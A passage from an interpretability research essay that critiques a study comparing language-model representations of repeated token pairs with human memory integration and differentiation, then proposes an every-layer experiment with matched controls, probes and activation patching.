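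The samples at high similarity are also small. The search found all 12 pairs per group up to a similarity of 0.8 but found fewer above that. Twelve pairs at two layers in three models make 72 combinations, but the paper's table lists 1,368 for a complete group in the middle layers during consolidation, probably because it counts each pair again at every repetition. The top group, from 0.9 to 0.95, has a count of 390 in the same phase and 74 during encoding, where complete groups have 540. These counts suggest roughly 10 to 20 combinations instead of 72, and measuring the same pair many times doesn't replace the missing ones. The groups between 0.7 and 0.8 are complete, so the decline above 0.7 doesn't depend entirely on the incomplete groups.

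The shortage may help explain the U. The search starts with two copies of one token. Early layers mostly reflect the token itself, so two copies may be more than 0.95 alike there, and the search would have to replace one of them to find a pair that fits any of the groups. The sets chosen at earlier layers would then contain few same-token pairs, and those sets show a steady decline. The dictionary words at the last layer also decline steadily, and their listed examples include no same-token pairs. The U appears only for the original set, where such pairs are common at high similarity. The paper doesn't list the pairs chosen at earlier layers, but it links to its code, so other researchers could check this quickly.

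### Integration without a link

Early and middle layers could also make x and y more alike by mixing part of the preceding token's vector into each state, as Arditi describes in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. Every x except the first has a y before it, so its state could pick up part of y's vector.

Suppose the vectors for x and y have length 1 and are at right angles, and mixing adds half of the preceding token's vector. The states are then:

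| | State at x | State at y | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First presentation | x | y + ½x | 0.45 |
| Later presentations | x + ½y | y + ½x | 0.80 |

The similarity rises by 0.35 although the model has learned nothing about what follows x. If the two vectors have a cosine of 0.6 instead of 0, the same calculation gives a rise of only 0.14, from 0.81 to 0.95. So mixing makes every pair more alike, but it has less effect on pairs that start out similar. Kolling and colleagues found a similar pattern in early and middle layers for pairs chosen at the last layer.

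The calculation predicts that the full rise will appear at the second presentation, when x first follows y. A rise that continued over many repetitions would need another explanation. Removing previous-token heads would also test this, but less cleanly, because induction circuits depend on them. In Arditi's grid task, removing the two strongest heads reduced accuracy from about 90% to below 60%, and removing the top 32 stopped the model from improving as the context grew. Removing previous-token heads while the model reads a repeated pair would probably eliminate the learning along with the mixing.

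### Reasons to measure every layer

Kolling and colleagues suggest systematically tracking representational change across layers. No 2026 study appears to have done this with repeated pairs, though several, including Kim's, have examined related changes with depth.

The comparison with the brain is another reason to measure earlier layers. Kolling and colleagues cite the view that integration is linked to one part of the hippocampus, CA1, and differentiation to another, the dentate gyrus, which was the only part where the dip in the human experiment was significant. If the brain can do both at once in different places, a single layer may be too little to compare it with. A model might also integrate a pair at one depth and separate it at another, though there is no good reason to match particular layers with particular brain regions.

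Earlier layers are worth measuring mainly because a middle layer may hold the learned link between x and y before later layers shift to predicting the next token. If integration appears in the middle layers and vanishes near the output, the differentiation at the last layer probably reflects the different tokens the model has to predict after x and y more than how it links them. If the U-shape appears in the middle layers even with proper controls, that would be much stronger evidence of a real parallel with human memory.

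### A proposed experiment

The following design would separate these explanations with models that researchers can run on one or two graphics cards.

To choose pairs, the study would place each of 1,000 single-token words in 20 random sequences of other words and record the states at every layer. It would use ten of the sequences to choose pairs and the other ten to measure their starting similarity, which removes most of the regression to the mean. Because every word has its own baseline, these runs give the starting similarity of all 499,500 possible pairs at every layer without a gradient search. The study would exclude same-token pairs, and it should leave out the high-similarity groups if they have too few pairs of different tokens.

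Every layer should be measured with the same learned pairs, because using different pairs could itself produce a difference between layers. Each learned pair then gets a control pair for each layer, matched to its starting similarity at that layer.

Each prompt mixes eight pairs in random order, as in x₃ y₃ x₇ y₇ x₁ y₁. Each cue x is followed by its own target y, but any cue can come next. The state at y therefore no longer has to predict x, which removes half of the mutual pull. Running the same pairs in the original x y x y format would show how much difference this makes.

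**Controls.** There are two:

- In *unpaired* prompts, the same 16 tokens appear equally often, but the researcher pairs cues with targets afresh each time. Both kinds of prompt end in x₁ y₁, with the same token before them. The last y₁ then follows x₁ either way, and only in the paired prompt could the model have expected it.
- In the *shuffled* comparison, the prompt stays the same but the researcher compares x₁ with y₅ instead of y₁. This shows how much all cues and targets drift together.

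Suppose the score for x₁ and y₁ rises from 0.30 to 0.55 in paired prompts and from 0.30 to 0.45 in unpaired ones. Then only 0.10 of the 0.25 rise comes from learning the pair.

Similarity is the cosine between two states after subtracting from each the average state at that layer and position, taken from the unpaired prompts. If the average came from the start of the text, a drift of all states would look like integration. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation is a useful second check, but it can add noise. Park and colleagues got similar but noisier results when they standardised the states in their grid experiment. The vectors in the lookup table are a good test of the code because they are the same everywhere in a prompt, so their similarity before the average is subtracted must not change.

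Measuring every layer is worthwhile because earlier work gives only a rough idea of where to expect the link. Armstrong and colleagues found that right answers were easiest to identify at about 65–70% of the depth in five models, but they tested no layer shallower than 60%. At that depth in Llama-3.2-1B, a direction based on simple averages pointed the wrong way, while one that compared right and wrong answers to the same question still worked. This is why matched comparisons matter in middle layers.

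The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Middle layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the pair makes the items alike | Paired items rise more than both controls | The rise may shrink or reverse |
| Mixing with the preceding token | Paired and unpaired items rise equally | No particular change |
| Prediction pull | Little change | The change depends on the output vectors of the tokens that x and y predict |
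| Regression to the mean | No slope once the baseline is independent | The same |
| Vocabulary interference | Weaker differentiation, since interference is lower | Stronger differentiation where interference is higher |

A model can link two items without making their states more alike, so each layer also needs two probes. The first identifies the target from the state at the cue, which corresponds to the prediction in Kim's experiment. The second identifies the cue from the state at the target, which corresponds to the stored record. Each probe predicts the lookup-table vector of the missing partner and picks the closest of the eight candidates in the prompt, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The test words must be absent from the probe's training data, and their partners must change from prompt to prompt. A layer where the second probe succeeds and the first fails would hold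 the link but not yet the prediction.

**Patching.** To find out whether the model uses the stored link, write two prompts that differ only in their pairs. In prompt A, x₁ goes with y₁ and x₂ with y₂. In prompt B, the targets are swapped. Both end in x₁. Copy the states at y₁ and y₂ in prompt A, at one layer, to the places where the same tokens stand in prompt B. The tokens stay the same, and only what their states record about the preceding cue changes. Kowalyshyn and colleagues use a convenient scale for such effects:

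$$E = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_B}{D_A - D_B}$$

Here $D$ is the score of y₁ minus the score of y₂ at the end of the prompt. An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means the model answered as in prompt A.

Copying the final state at x₁ would be easier but less informative, because in late layers that state already contains the answer. When Kowalyshyn and colleagues copied final states between their grid and ring prompts, the effect on neighbours that the model hadn't seen in the receiving prompt became positive only by layer 26 of 32.

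A last intervention would test whether the model relies on the similarity. If learning has moved the state at x₁ towards y₁ in some middle layer, researchers could undo only that movement and run the later layers on the changed state. As a control, they could move the state by the same distance in a random direction. If undoing the movement lowers the probability of y₁ no more than the control does, the model wasn't relying on the similarity.

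The result might also depend on how soon the model has to use the link, since Lepori and colleagues found that models could hardly use a layout learned from the prompt after a delay of a few tokens. They gave the models three completed rounds of the task as demonstrations. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) used up to 16 and found that relatively more of the attention from the final position then went to the walk, especially in the middle and later layers. The patching would therefore be worth repeating with a few tokens between the cue and the answer, both with and without such demonstrations.
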